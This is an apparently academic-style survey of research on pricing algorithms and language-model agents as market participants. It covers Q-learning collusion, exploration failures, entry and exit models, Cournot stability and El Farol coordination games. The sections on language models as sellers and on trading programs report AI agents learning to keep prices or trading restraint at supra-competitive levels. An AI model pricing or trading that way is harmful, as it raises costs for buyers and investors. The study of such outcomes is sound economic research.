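Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market. They confirmed that a one-period price cut is usually unprofitable, as it was in 92% of pairs. But this test requires the seller that cuts its price to return to its old strategy immediately afterwards. They therefore also calculated the most profitable sequence of prices for each program when its partner's strategy was frozen. Switching to this sequence raised profit by 17.5% on average, and at least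 one program could gain in every pair but one.

Both results can be right because, as exploration fades, the programs hardly ever visit most of the 225 states, and their tables list poor prices for those states. A seller that cuts its price and then follows its own table will use those poor prices, but one that works out a better sequence of prices can profit from the cut. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the earlier finding that half of the sessions were equilibria relied on a check for single changes at the usual prices, which would miss such sequences.

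Part of the gap may come from training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their programs for a fixed two million periods. When they instead trained five pairs until behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the best plan gained 10.4%, which is still a lot, although five pairs is a small sample.

They also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, just as it did after a price cut. I would expect a human cartel to welcome the rise, but the rival's response is weaker evidence against punishment, because a strategy that punishes every departure from the usual prices can still be an equilibrium. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so those pairs were bound to return to high prices after a forced cut.

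The best-reply calculation should count most, because in a Nash equilibrium neither program could earn more by changing only its own strategy. By that standard, nearly all of these pairs are not in equilibrium. Their prices stay high because neither program tries the strategies that would earn it more against its partner. An owner would also have trouble finding those strategies, since the calculation requires the rival's full table.

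### Faster learners

Another problem with the original result is that learning took 850,000 periods, which is about 97 years if sellers change prices every hour. Q-learning is slow because it updates one cell of its table at a time, so it learns nothing about a price of 1.70 from what happened at 1.69.

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced the tables with neural networks that can set any price in a range and generalise from each price to similar ones. These programs, called soft actor-critics, also learn where to explore. They could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly price changes, but the average profit gain over 100 runs was only about 30%, and runs varied from 10% to 60%.

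Frick also tested forced one-period price cuts, and 36% of them were unprofitable. This does not by itself show that the sellers had learned to punish cuts, because 41% of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price. A seller near the Nash price is already close to its best reply, so it has almost nothing to gain from a cut even if nobody punishes it. After unprofitable cuts, the rival cut its price and both sellers then gradually raised theirs, which is better evidence of punishment.

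Most of the profitable price cuts raised profit by only hundredths of a percent, so a seller would have little reason to make them. But Frick tested cuts lasting one period, and some lasting five, rather than calculating the most profitable plan. The experiments with Q-learning show that this can make a large difference.

### High prices from poor exploration

Sellers can also end up with high prices when punishment is impossible. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies programs that observe only their own actions and profits, and have no information about whether a rival exists. Each chooses a high or a low price in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each seller earns 3 if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If one seller undercuts the other, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0.

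Two identical programs with no randomness start the same way and earn the same profits, so they always choose the same price. Each learns that a high price earns 3 and a low price earns 2, and both settle on the high price. Undercutting would earn 4, but neither program learns this because both always cut their prices at the same time. If the programs keep choosing at random some of the time, they sometimes undercut each other and learn that the low price is better. Douglas and colleagues prove that high prices always emerge with identical deterministic programs, never persist with a broad class of permanently random ones, and sometimes emerge when the randomness fades.

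Sellers that estimate demand from past sales can make a similar mistake. Each of the two shops from the previous section sells 100 units minus twice its own price plus the other shop's price, and their Nash price is 33.3. If their prices happen to move together, a shop that ignores its rival sees its sales fall by only one unit when it raises its price by one. It concludes that demand is 100 minus its price and charges 50, which is the monopoly price.

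*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that prices can start to move together in this way even when sellers experiment independently. Two other studies it discusses find that independent experiments lead to the Nash price, and that high prices require sellers to coordinate their experiments or imitate each other. It is therefore unclear how often this mistake occurs in practice.

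Other researchers have changed how Q-learning programs explore or what they observe. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites work by Abada et al. in which programs that explored enough did not keep prices high. Frick cites Asker et al., who let programs update the value of every price each period by estimating what that price would have earned. Prices then usually fell to the Nash level. Together, these results make poor exploration a convincing explanation for many, though not necessarily all, of the high prices in simulations.

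These causes need different remedies. A ban on software that reacts to rivals' prices would prevent punishment, but it would not affect the programs that Douglas and colleagues study, which don't observe rivals' prices.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't have to learn to set prices from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 periods. Each copy saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating or punishing.

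Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they repeated that the model should not do anything that undermines profitability. In the second, they noted that a seller who charges less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the Nash level with both prompts, but the first prompt led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Sellers with no intention of colluding could easily write either prompt. The results also held with GPT-5.2, a more recent model.

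Fish and colleagues tested whether the models' written plans affected their prices. They rewound the simulations, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set prices again. Prices rose by about 5% of the gap between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The replacement also erased the model's other notes, which may have affected prices, but the opposite effects of the two kinds of sentence suggest that their content mattered.

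The evidence that the models punish price cuts is less convincing. With the prompt that led to higher prices, a seller whose rival had charged 10 cents less tended to charge about 1 cent less in the next period, and this response faded over time. If the response to a large cut were proportional, a seller that cut its price from 1.93 to 1.66 would gain about 7 in the first period and lose less than 3 afterwards. The measured response is an average, though, and the models may punish large cuts more harshly. They may also keep prices high to avoid a price war that their rival would never start.

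Results also depend on what information the model gets and how often it acts. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, models that got the full price history and set a price every period kept prices high, even in a market where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. Models that got only summaries and chose a set of probabilities for the next 25 periods moved towards the Nash price when they competed with copies of themselves.

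### Traders who hold back

Similar behaviour can arise in securities markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates several Q-learning programs that know what an asset is worth and trade on that knowledge. They trade alongside participants who buy and sell at random (noise traders), investors who respond to the price but not to information about the asset, and a market maker who sets the price. If the informed programs trade aggressively, the price moves towards the asset's true value and their profits shrink, so they earn more if they all hold back.

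Dou and colleagues find two ways in which this happens.

| | Price triggers | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| When it arises | Little noise trading, and prices that follow the asset's value loosely | Much noise trading, or prices that follow the asset's value closely |
| What keeps traders cautious | If the price strays too far from the expected level, all of them trade aggressively for a while | They undervalue aggressive trading and stop trying it |
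| Effect of more noise trading | Weakens it | Strengthens it |
| Effect of caring more about future profit | Strengthens it | Little |
| Who mainly loses money to them | Investors who ignore information | Noise traders |

The learning bias arises because bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck. Suppose aggressive trading earns 12 on average, with wide variation, while cautious trading always earns 10. If a lucky run raises a program's estimate for aggressive trading to 15, the program keeps trading aggressively and the estimate drifts back to 12. If an unlucky run lowers the estimate to 9, the program switches to cautious trading and the estimate may stay too low.

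Price triggers can form a Nash equilibrium, as repeated-game theory predicts. Dou and colleagues prove that they can't form one when there is too much noise trading or when prices are too efficient, because traders can't detect cheating from the price without also losing the profit from holding back. Yet the simulated programs still earned more than the competitive profit under those conditions. An economist who assumed rational traders would have ruled out this outcome, which is not a Nash equilibrium because a trader with correct beliefs would earn more by trading more aggressively.

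### How much depends on the algorithm

Critics of this research can point out that different algorithms produce very different prices. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared Q-learning tables with two neural-network algorithms, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in three kinds of market. Q-learning tables tended to produce the highest prices, while the neural networks usually ended up closer to the Nash price. The neural networks also soon earned more than already trained Q-learning programs, which gives firms a reason to replace the software that best sustains high prices.

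| Sellers | Study | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning tables | Calvano and colleagues | Profit gain of 70% to 90% |
| Soft actor-critics | Frick | Profit gain of about 30% |
| PPO | Deng and colleagues | Close to the Nash price |
| PPO | Frick | Profit gain above 80%, without punishment |
| Two copies of UCB, a deterministic learner | *How language model agents reshape price competition* | Close to the highest price allowed |
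| Pairs of standard learners without UCB | *How language model agents reshape price competition* | Competitive in 20 of 21 pairings |
| GPT-4 | Fish and colleagues | Above the Nash price, with the amount depending on the prompt |

The two rows for PPO are the most worrying, because the same algorithm gave opposite results. The studies used different settings, and Frick's figure is for an early stage, after about 5,000 periods. A researcher could choose an algorithm and settings to show either that algorithms raise prices or that they don't. Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that firms set prices with Q-learning, the subject of most of this research.

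Still, the simulations show what equilibrium theory left open, namely which of the many possible prices a particular program tends to reach and how long it takes. They also show that programs can stop at prices that are not an equilibrium, but researchers had to calculate best replies to establish this, which is equilibrium analysis. A seller may keep its price because a cut would reduce its profit or because it has never tried one, and the simulated prices alone look the same in both cases.

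### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. Bichler and colleagues report that in local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% after both adopted pricing software, while prices did not change where a station had no local competitor. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted the software.

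These comparisons suggest that the software weakened competition between the stations. If it had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. If it had helped each station separately, a station's margins should have risen even when it was the only adopter.

It doesn't show how the programs kept prices high. They might have learned to punish price cuts, or stopped exploring before they found out that undercutting was profitable. They might also have followed a fixed rule to match any price cut quickly, which would discourage cuts without any learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others.

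Margins rose gradually over about two years, which is consistent with learning. But Frick notes that in another study of petrol stations, people took about as long to learn to coordinate prices, so the timing doesn't show whether the software or its users were learning. The timing also fits the simulations poorly, because German stations changed their prices about once an hour, and at that pace even Frick's faster programs would have needed about six years.

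Competition authorities could learn more than researchers who see only prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated copy of its market. Besides forcing one-period price cuts, investigators would have to calculate whether any other pricing plan would earn the firm more.

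## What happens when firms enter and leave

Most simulations of pricing software fix the number of sellers at the start. In real markets, profits attract new firms and losses drive firms out. Suppose the price is 120 minus total output, production costs nothing, and staying in business costs a firm 400 per period. If firms play the one-shot Nash equilibrium, the market has room for five of them, each selling 20 units at a price of 20. If they learn to share the monopoly output of 60 units, the price is 60 and the market has room for nine. Buyers then pay three times as much per unit, but each firm's revenue is still 400, which just covers the cost of staying in business.

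The free-entry condition is consistent with both answers, and an economist can't tell which applies without knowing how firms will set prices after they enter.

### Firms that foresee prices

Some equilibrium models follow individual firms as they come and go. Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that over 40% of manufacturing firms disappear within five years and new ones take their place. In the model, each firm is too small to affect the price, and its productivity drifts up and down at random. It pays a fixed cost every period. A new firm also pays a set-up cost that it can't recover, and only then learns how productive it is. The value of a firm is

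value = this period's profit + β × max(0, expected value next period),

where β is the weight on the future and 0 is what the firm gets by leaving. Firms therefore leave once their productivity falls below a threshold, and new firms arrive until the expected value of a new firm equals the set-up cost.

In a simple version, a firm pays 50 to set up and then finds out whether its product works. Half the products don't work, and those firms close at once. A working firm makes 10 units a year, pays 20 a year in fixed costs, and has a one-in-five chance each year of becoming obsolete. It lasts five years on average, so at a price p it earns 5 × (10p − 20) in total, ignoring interest. A new firm has a 50% chance of earning this, so it expects to earn 25p − 50. Setting this equal to the setup cost of 50 gives a price of 4. If buyers want 1,000 units at that price, the industry has 100 working firms.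 Every year 20 of them close and 40 new ones set up, half of which work.

The 40 set up because they expect a price of 4, and the price will be 4 only if 40 set up. Hopenhayn assumes that firms have "perfect foresight on future prices". This is possible in principle because, with enough firms, good and bad luck cancel out, so somebody who knew the costs, the demand and every firm's productivity could calculate the price for every future year. Hopenhayn proves that there is exactly one equilibrium path from any starting point. Most of the paper is about the stationary equilibrium, in which firms come and go but the price and the number of firms stay the same.

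Ericson and Pakes (1995), in *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, model firms that invest in research or exploration without knowing whether it will pay off. The firms have rational expectations, so they know the true odds of success. Ericson and Pakes look for a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on current conditions that affect profits (*Dynamic Games*, 2021). The industry never stops changing, but they prove that it is ergodic, which means roughly that its starting point doesn't affect how often it has, say, two firms in the long run.

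*A Framework for Applied Dynamic Analysis in I.O* describes a program that computes equilibrium strategies for firms that can enter and leave a market, then simulates the industry from any starting point the user chooses. The second step closely resembles agent-based simulation because the firms follow rules, but the economist derives those rules from the assumption that every firm plays a best reply.

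If two identical firms consider a market with room for one, and both follow the same rule without randomising, either both enter or neither does. According to *Computable Markov-perfect industry dynamics*, the Ericson–Pakes model is guaranteed to have an equilibrium only if firms can randomise their entry and exit. To remove the need for randomising, the paper gives each firm a set-up cost that its rivals can't see, and a firm enters if its own cost is low enough. Two copies of the same AI agent would have different set-up costs only if their owners did.

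### Firms that follow routines

In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter simulated firms that have no foresight. Each firm keeps its production method while profits are acceptable, and looks for a better method or copies a rival's when profits fall too low. Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink, so better methods spread even though no firm calculates its best action.

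In Robert Axtell's model of firms, the workers in a firm split its output equally, and each chooses how hard to work. They can move to another firm or found a new one if that would make them better off. A successful firm attracts workers, but as it grows, each worker's effort has less effect on their own pay, so they work less. The most productive workers then leave, and the firm shrinks. No firm lasts forever, but the mix of small and large firms settles into a pattern close to that of US firms.

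Totals also stay steady in Hopenhayn's stationary equilibrium while firms constantly enter and leave, so we can't tell from them whether firms foresee prices. The models differ more after a change. If demand jumps, exactly the right number of new firms enter in Hopenhayn's model, whereas too many may enter if firms react to last year's profits.

Some agent-based models don't explain why firms enter. In *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025), a new firm replaces each bankrupt one. The new firm copies a randomly chosen survivor and starts with no debt and one employee. The number of firms therefore never changes, and the model can't produce a rush of new firms or an empty market. Hopenhayn's equilibrium model explains entry better, because its firms enter for profit.

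### How a fourth firm can destabilise a market

Entry can lower the equilibrium price and also stop the market from reaching it. In the market from the start of this section, the price is 120 minus total output. Here we leave out the cost of staying in business, and each firm plays its best reply to the others' output last period, which is half the difference between 120 and that output. At equilibrium, each of n firms produces 120/(n + 1) units, and the price is also 120/(n + 1). Full best replies multiply an error that all firms share by −(n − 1)/2 each period, which gives the −1.5 in the earlier example with four sellers. The table shows what an error of 1 becomes after one period.

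| Firms | Equilibrium price | Error if firms move all the way to the best reply | Error if they move halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 17.1 | −2.5 | −0.75 |
| 7 | 15 | −3 | −1 |
| 8 | 13.3 | −3.5 | −1.25 |

Suppose three firms are at equilibrium, each selling 30 units at a price of 30. A fourth firm sees 90 units on sale and adds 15, which lowers the price to 15. The other three cut back and the price jumps to 37.5. It then falls to 3.75, rises to 54.4 and drops to zero. Eventually the four firms alternate between producing 60 units each, when the price is zero, and producing nothing, when the price is 120, so none of them earns anything.

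If the firms move only halfway to their best replies, the price after the fourth firm enters is 22.5, then 24.4, then 23.9, and it settles at 24. When n firms each move a fraction k of the way, they reach equilibrium if k is below 4/(n + 1), which for halfway moves means fewer than seven firms.

Economists credit the result for full best replies to Theocharis (1960), although *The Cournot–Theocharis problem reconsidered* (Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz, 2008) notes that Palander had made the argument in 1939. *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets* (Villanova, Paradís and colleagues, 2012) recounts the responses to Theocharis. McManus and Quandt showed in 1961 that the market is stable with any number of firms if they adjust continuously towards their best replies. Fisher reached the same conclusion but added that "the tendency to instability does rise with the number of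 sellers". Villanova and colleagues wonder what this means. The formula above gives it one exact meaning, which is that the largest safe adjustment shrinks as the number of firms grows. Four firms can safely move up to 80% of the way to their best replies each period, while 39 firms can move only up to 10%.

Other assumptions also affect how many firms make the equilibrium unstable. If each extra unit costs a firm 1 more than the last, full best replies become unstable above four firms rather than above three. If some firms always produce their equilibrium output, only the remaining firms count towards instability. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, extra competitors can make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011)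 lets firms switch between rules and obtains Theocharis's limit as a special case.

Entry can raise the equilibrium price. Villanova and colleagues construct a market in which every new firm raises it, because each extra unit costs smaller firms more to produce.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested the instability result on students. Groups of four chose quantities for 40 periods in a market where the equilibrium total was 79.2 units. A calculator showed them the best reply to any total they entered for the other firms. If they had always played the best reply to last period's output, the total would have ended up swinging between 0 and 198. Instead, it averaged about 83 over the last 35 periods and varied less in the second half of the experiment than in the first. In a second version, chance often prevented students from changing their quantity,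 which should have stabilised the market, but the results were about the same.

The students avoided the explosion because they didn't follow the rule. Only about 5% of their moves went exactly to the best reply, while about half stopped well short of it and a fifth went the wrong way. Huck and colleagues found that a mixture of playing best replies and imitating the other firms' average fitted the data best. With four firms, this mixture is stable if best replies have less than 80% of the weight.

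Software could press that button every time, so it may not be as stable as the students were. Language models don't necessarily play best replies, though. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) had them choose output and investment using feedback on past results. When the models competed against each other, they produced less than the Nash quantity, and prices were sometimes at least double the Nash price.

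### A market with a hundred possible entrants

Suppose 100 agents each decide, in every round, whether to enter a market that pays every entrant 60 minus the number of entrants. Staying out pays nothing. The market is in equilibrium with 59 or 60 entrants. If there are 59, each earns 1 and a 60th would earn nothing. If there are 60, each earns nothing but wouldn't gain by leaving. There are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose which agents enter, so an agent can't work out from the equilibrium number whether to enter.

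Now suppose every agent enters if fewer than 60 entered in the last round, and otherwise stays out. After an empty round, all 100 enter and lose 40 each. They all stay out of the next round, and the cycle repeats forever. The outcome changes if only some agents reconsider each round while the others repeat their last choice.

| Agents that reconsider each round | Entrants in the long run |
|---|---|
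| All | Alternates between 0 and 100 |
| Half | Alternates between about 33 and 67 |
| A tenth | Stays between about 54 and 64 |
| One | 59 or 60 |

(The rows for a half and a tenth assume that the same share of entrants and non-entrants reconsider.)

When agents switch one at a time, the market settles because this is a potential game, meaning that a single function rises whenever an agent gains by switching. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) credits Rosenthal with showing in 1973 that all congestion games, in which a choice pays less the more agents make it, are potential games. Here, the function is the sum 59 + 58 + 57 and so on, with one term per entrant, and it is largest with 59 or 60 entrants.

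Defenders of equilibrium analysis can object, as with the cobweb cycle, that agents would notice the pattern and profit from it. One agent could, by earning 59 in every round that the others sit out, but not if all 100 notice at once. Suppose they all expect the number of entrants from two rounds ago to repeat itself. After one empty round and one full one, they expect an empty round, so they all enter. The market then alternates between two full rounds and two empty ones, and their forecasts are wrong every time. If they all notice the new cycle and respond to it in the same way, they replace it with another.

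The four firms in the earlier example have the same problem. *Rational expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis problem* (Puu, 2006) concludes that firms in a simple market of that kind can't foresee the results of each other's actions. This is too strong as a general claim, because firms that all expect the equilibrium output will be right. But firms that learn from an observed cycle may never come to expect that output. The objection is strongest if agents notice the cycle at different times or react to it differently.

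People seem to differ enough from one another to coordinate their entry into markets. *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998) reports quick convergence in games with 12 players. In *An experimental study of coordination and learning*, Rapoport, Seale and Winter found that players coordinated remarkably well overall, even when they chose between two markets whose capacities changed randomly every round.

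This success is at the level of the group. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) points out that the average number of entrants in earlier experiments was close to equilibrium, but individual players' choices didn't match any Nash equilibrium. Duffy and Hopkins prove that under two standard types of learning, some players eventually always enter and the rest always stay out. Players who have done well from entering make a habit of it, and their presence discourages the others.

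To see whether people do this, Duffy and Hopkins ran the same game for 100 rounds. Players who knew only their own earnings didn't begin to sort themselves until near the end. Telling players how many others had entered made little difference, but players who saw each individual's choices sorted themselves much faster. The learning models hadn't predicted this effect. A hundred rounds would take a century if firms made one entry decision a year, but less than two hours if software made one every minute.

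The El Farol problem, which W. Brian Arthur described in 1994, is closely related to these games. People enjoy a bar in Santa Fe only if it isn't too crowded, and they must decide whether to go without knowing what the others will do. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reviews earlier work on the problem. Simple programs with different strategies can keep attendance near the bar's capacity. People in an experiment by Chmura and Pitz did worse, with frequent extremes in attendance, and rarely reached a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs may explain some of the difference from the entry games, where an extra entrant lowers the others' payoffs only a little. One guest too many at the bar can spoil the evening for everyone.

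### Language models at El Farol

Mori and Johnson had three or four language models play this game for 30 to 100 rounds, with room for one or two of them. A model scored 1 point for going when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost 1 point otherwise. Too many went in 72.5% of rounds with larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller ones. If each model had gone at random with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of models, too many would have gone in 26% of rounds with three models and one place, and in 31% with four models and two places. Mori and Johnson conclude that language models often do worse than coin flips.

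That comparison is unfair to the models, because they were told to maximise their own score and the random rule doesn't do that. With three agents and one place, an agent whose rivals follow the rule wins 44% of the time by going and 11% by staying away, so it should always go. In the Nash equilibrium where all three go with the same probability, that probability is one half, and the bar is too crowded in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two places, it is too crowded in 57% of rounds at the same kind of equilibrium. The smaller models' result is therefore about what equilibrium theory predicts.

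The larger models did worse than that, but Mori and Johnson caution that their comparison of model sizes doesn't hold everything else constant. They also gave some agents personalities, such as an optimist who expects the bar to be quiet.

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes a larger group of agents that could talk to each other. Mori and Johnson report that the 20 agents formed social groups and that attendance stayed slightly above capacity.

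In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one small model play a version of the El Farol bar game. They gave the copies an anonymous summary of the previous round and varied how many of the others' past choices each could see. The group tended to do worse as its members saw more, though not with every increase. The agents avoided what they had seen others do, and because many had seen the same choices, they went to the bar or stayed away together.

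Duffy and Hopkins found the opposite with people, who coordinated faster when they could see everybody's choices. This isn't a clean comparison of people with AI, because the two games differ and Ilami and Heydari used a single model with seven billion parameters for only 20 rounds. But the contrast fits the worked example, in which agents cause damage by reacting to the same information in the same way at the same time.

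### New AI sellers

There is little direct evidence on how AI agents enter markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that AI systems are easy to duplicate. Copying may make entry cheaper, and in the stripped-down version of Hopenhayn's model, cutting the set-up cost from 50 to 10 lowers the equilibrium price from 4 to 2.4. But copies can also arrive quickly and may all react alike, which is the worst case in both worked examples. These are predictions from simple models, and nobody can yet say which effect would be stronger in practice.

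*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market that a new AI model joins halfway through. At each step, five of ten simulated users choose a model and ask it a factual question, and they become more likely to return to it if the answer is right. Six models compete for 100 steps, and a seventh joins for the next 100. In one run the newcomer is Qwen3, the best at these questions, and in the other it is DeepSeek V3.2, which is average. All seven compete in the second half of both runs, so comparing a model's share of questions in that half between the runs shows how much it loses by arriving late.

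| Model | Share in proportion to accuracy | Share if Qwen3 arrives late | Share if DeepSeek arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Four others together | 37.5% | 23.0% | 14.4% |

Qwen3 seems to have lost more than a third of its share by arriving late, and much of that share went to Kimi. In the table, DeepSeek did about as well when it arrived late as when it was there from the start. That is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' interpretation of the DeepSeek run as a sign that newcomers struggle in a market that one model already dominates.

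Concentration rose after entry in both runs. The usual index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, went from 1,941 to 2,430 when Qwen3 joined and from 3,177 to 3,789 when DeepSeek did. But users also had another 100 steps to find out which models were best. This probably explains why Qwen3's share rose from 51.6% to 57.8% after DeepSeek arrived, since a new rival would hardly have helped it. The simulation has ten users and no prices, and the researchers chose when the new model arrived, so it is about how users find a new product and doesn't show when sellers would choose to enter.

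There is more evidence on exit. In *CEO Arena* (2026), language models run companies in markets of eight for 500 simulated days, and a company leaves if its cash balance falls below zero. *Market-Bench* (2026) also removes firms that run out of money. Both simulations force these firms out, whereas in Hopenhayn's model a firm chooses to leave as soon as it expects to lose money by staying.

Language models may not stay out of a market when trading would lose them money. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers could stay out and earn nothing, but those whose objective was efficiency often traded at a loss. Some self-interested buyers also kept buying when they would have earned more by staying out. In a similar experiment with people, only 50% to 60% of sellers took part, but they had more reason to stay out because they earned $1.60 for doing so.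 If AI sellers stay in a market despite their losses, it can remain overcrowded for longer than the free-entry condition predicts.

Only one of the main experiments with pricing algorithms comes close to testing entry. In it, Calvano and colleagues had a third seller enter and leave at random. Profits fell, but prices stayed above the Nash level. Profits probably fell partly because the programs had more to learn, since remembering a third price raised the number of situations in their tables from 225 to 3,375. But the third seller came and went regardless of profit, so the experiment can't show whether high prices would attract enough rivals to bring prices down.

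## How markets of language-model agents adjust

Researchers have put language models into several well-studied markets, including Smith's classroom auction, and into the economy of a simulated town. The outcomes are often far from the competitive equilibrium. This alone doesn't refute equilibrium analysis, because economists also have equilibrium models of bargaining and of sticky prices (prices that firms leave unchanged when demand changes). An economist using the right one of these models might have predicted the same outcome.

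### Smith's auction without the students

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeats Smith's first test with language models as traders. The 11 buyers and 11 sellers have the same limits as Smith's students, so at the competitive equilibrium six units again sell at $2.00 each. A run has five rounds of up to 300 turns, and each trader can trade one unit per round. On each turn, the program picks a trader at random, shows it the highest bid, the lowest offer and the market's history, and lets it name a price. A buyer who bids at least as much as the lowest offer buys at that offer immediately. A lower bid stands if it beats the highest bid so far and otherwise has no effect. The same rules apply to sellers in reverse.

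The researchers ran this market ten times with each of three models. They measured price dispersion, the typical distance of prices from equilibrium as a percentage of the equilibrium price. A dispersion of 3.5 means trades are typically about 7 cents away from an equilibrium price of $2.00.

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Allocative efficiency, round 5 |
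|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 11.8 | 3.5 | $2.03 | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | $2.13 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | $2.24 | 4.1 | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, moved fairly steadily towards equilibrium, and its prices in the fifth round were about as dispersed as the students' prices in the first. The comparison with people uses a single session from Smith's experiment. No efficiency figure is given for that session, but six trades at close to $2.00 leave almost no gains from trade unrealised. Gode and Sunder's random bidders also came close to 100% efficiency, under somewhat different rules, so traders don't need intelligence to do better than these models did.

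The result for the smallest model is surprising, but the researchers warn that they didn't design the experiment to test model size. They compared two sizes from one developer and one model from another.

Jia and Yuan repeated Smith's experiment with language models in 2024 and reported no convergence. Their program recorded the prices that agents posted and matched any bid and offer that crossed, without requiring each new price to improve on the last. The newer study changed both the market's rules and the models, and averaged over repeated runs, so we can't tell whether one market now partly converges because of better models or different rules.

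### One cent at a time

When agents improved a bid or offer, most of the time they did so by a single cent. GPT-5.4 agents also rarely accepted a price until the gap between the best bid and the lowest offer had almost closed. If that gap starts at $1.00, closing it takes about 100 turns, so about three trades fit in a round of 300 turns. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round.

The researchers accept that longer rounds might produce more trades, but argue that a slow market is less efficient while it adjusts. This is reasonable, but the instructions stated only that a round would end when orders reached a cap, not what the cap was, so an agent could hardly judge how much it risked by waiting.

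A competitive equilibrium doesn't describe how trading unfolds over time, so an economist can't use it to predict this shortage of trades. A bargaining model could produce the shortage by assuming that traders see no loss in waiting and that the market closes without warning. But the economist would have to know which language models produce agents that behave this way. Gemini agents accepted prices when the gap was still about 50 cents on average, so holding out for the last cent doesn't explain why their trades fell from 5.4 in the first round to 3.3 in the fourth.

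GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a buyer and as a seller. More than 90% of the sellers' price cuts were by one cent, while nearly 40% of the buyers' increases were by more than 25 cents. This helps explain why the average price was above $2.00 in every round. Buyers and sellers have mirror-image limits in this market, so the difference must come from GPT-5.4 mini itself. An economist could include impatient buyers in a bargaining model, but would have had no reason to assume them based on the market alone.

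GPT-5.4's opening prices are even harder to explain. Once one side had made the first offer, agents on the other side almost always opened at exactly their own limit. An agent would earn nothing if another trader accepted that price, yet it could have opened at a more profitable one and revised it later. Models of profit-maximising traders don't normally predict this.

These habits also make it harder to detect collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* notes that other researchers have treated high prices and repeated one-cent price cuts as signs that language models are colluding. Both appeared in this experiment without any sign that the traders were coordinating. Before investigators treat a price as collusive, they need to know what the same models would charge without collusion.

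### When traders know each other's limits

Smith's traders knew only their own limits. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps by running ten models in a smaller auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader names one price and can't revise it. The program pairs the highest bid with the lowest offer, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, and the auction stops at the first pair whose bid is below its offer.

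In the coarse version, agents know the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost. In the full version, they know every exact value and cost. The table shows the share of the possible gains that five of the models realised across 30 markets.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
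| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

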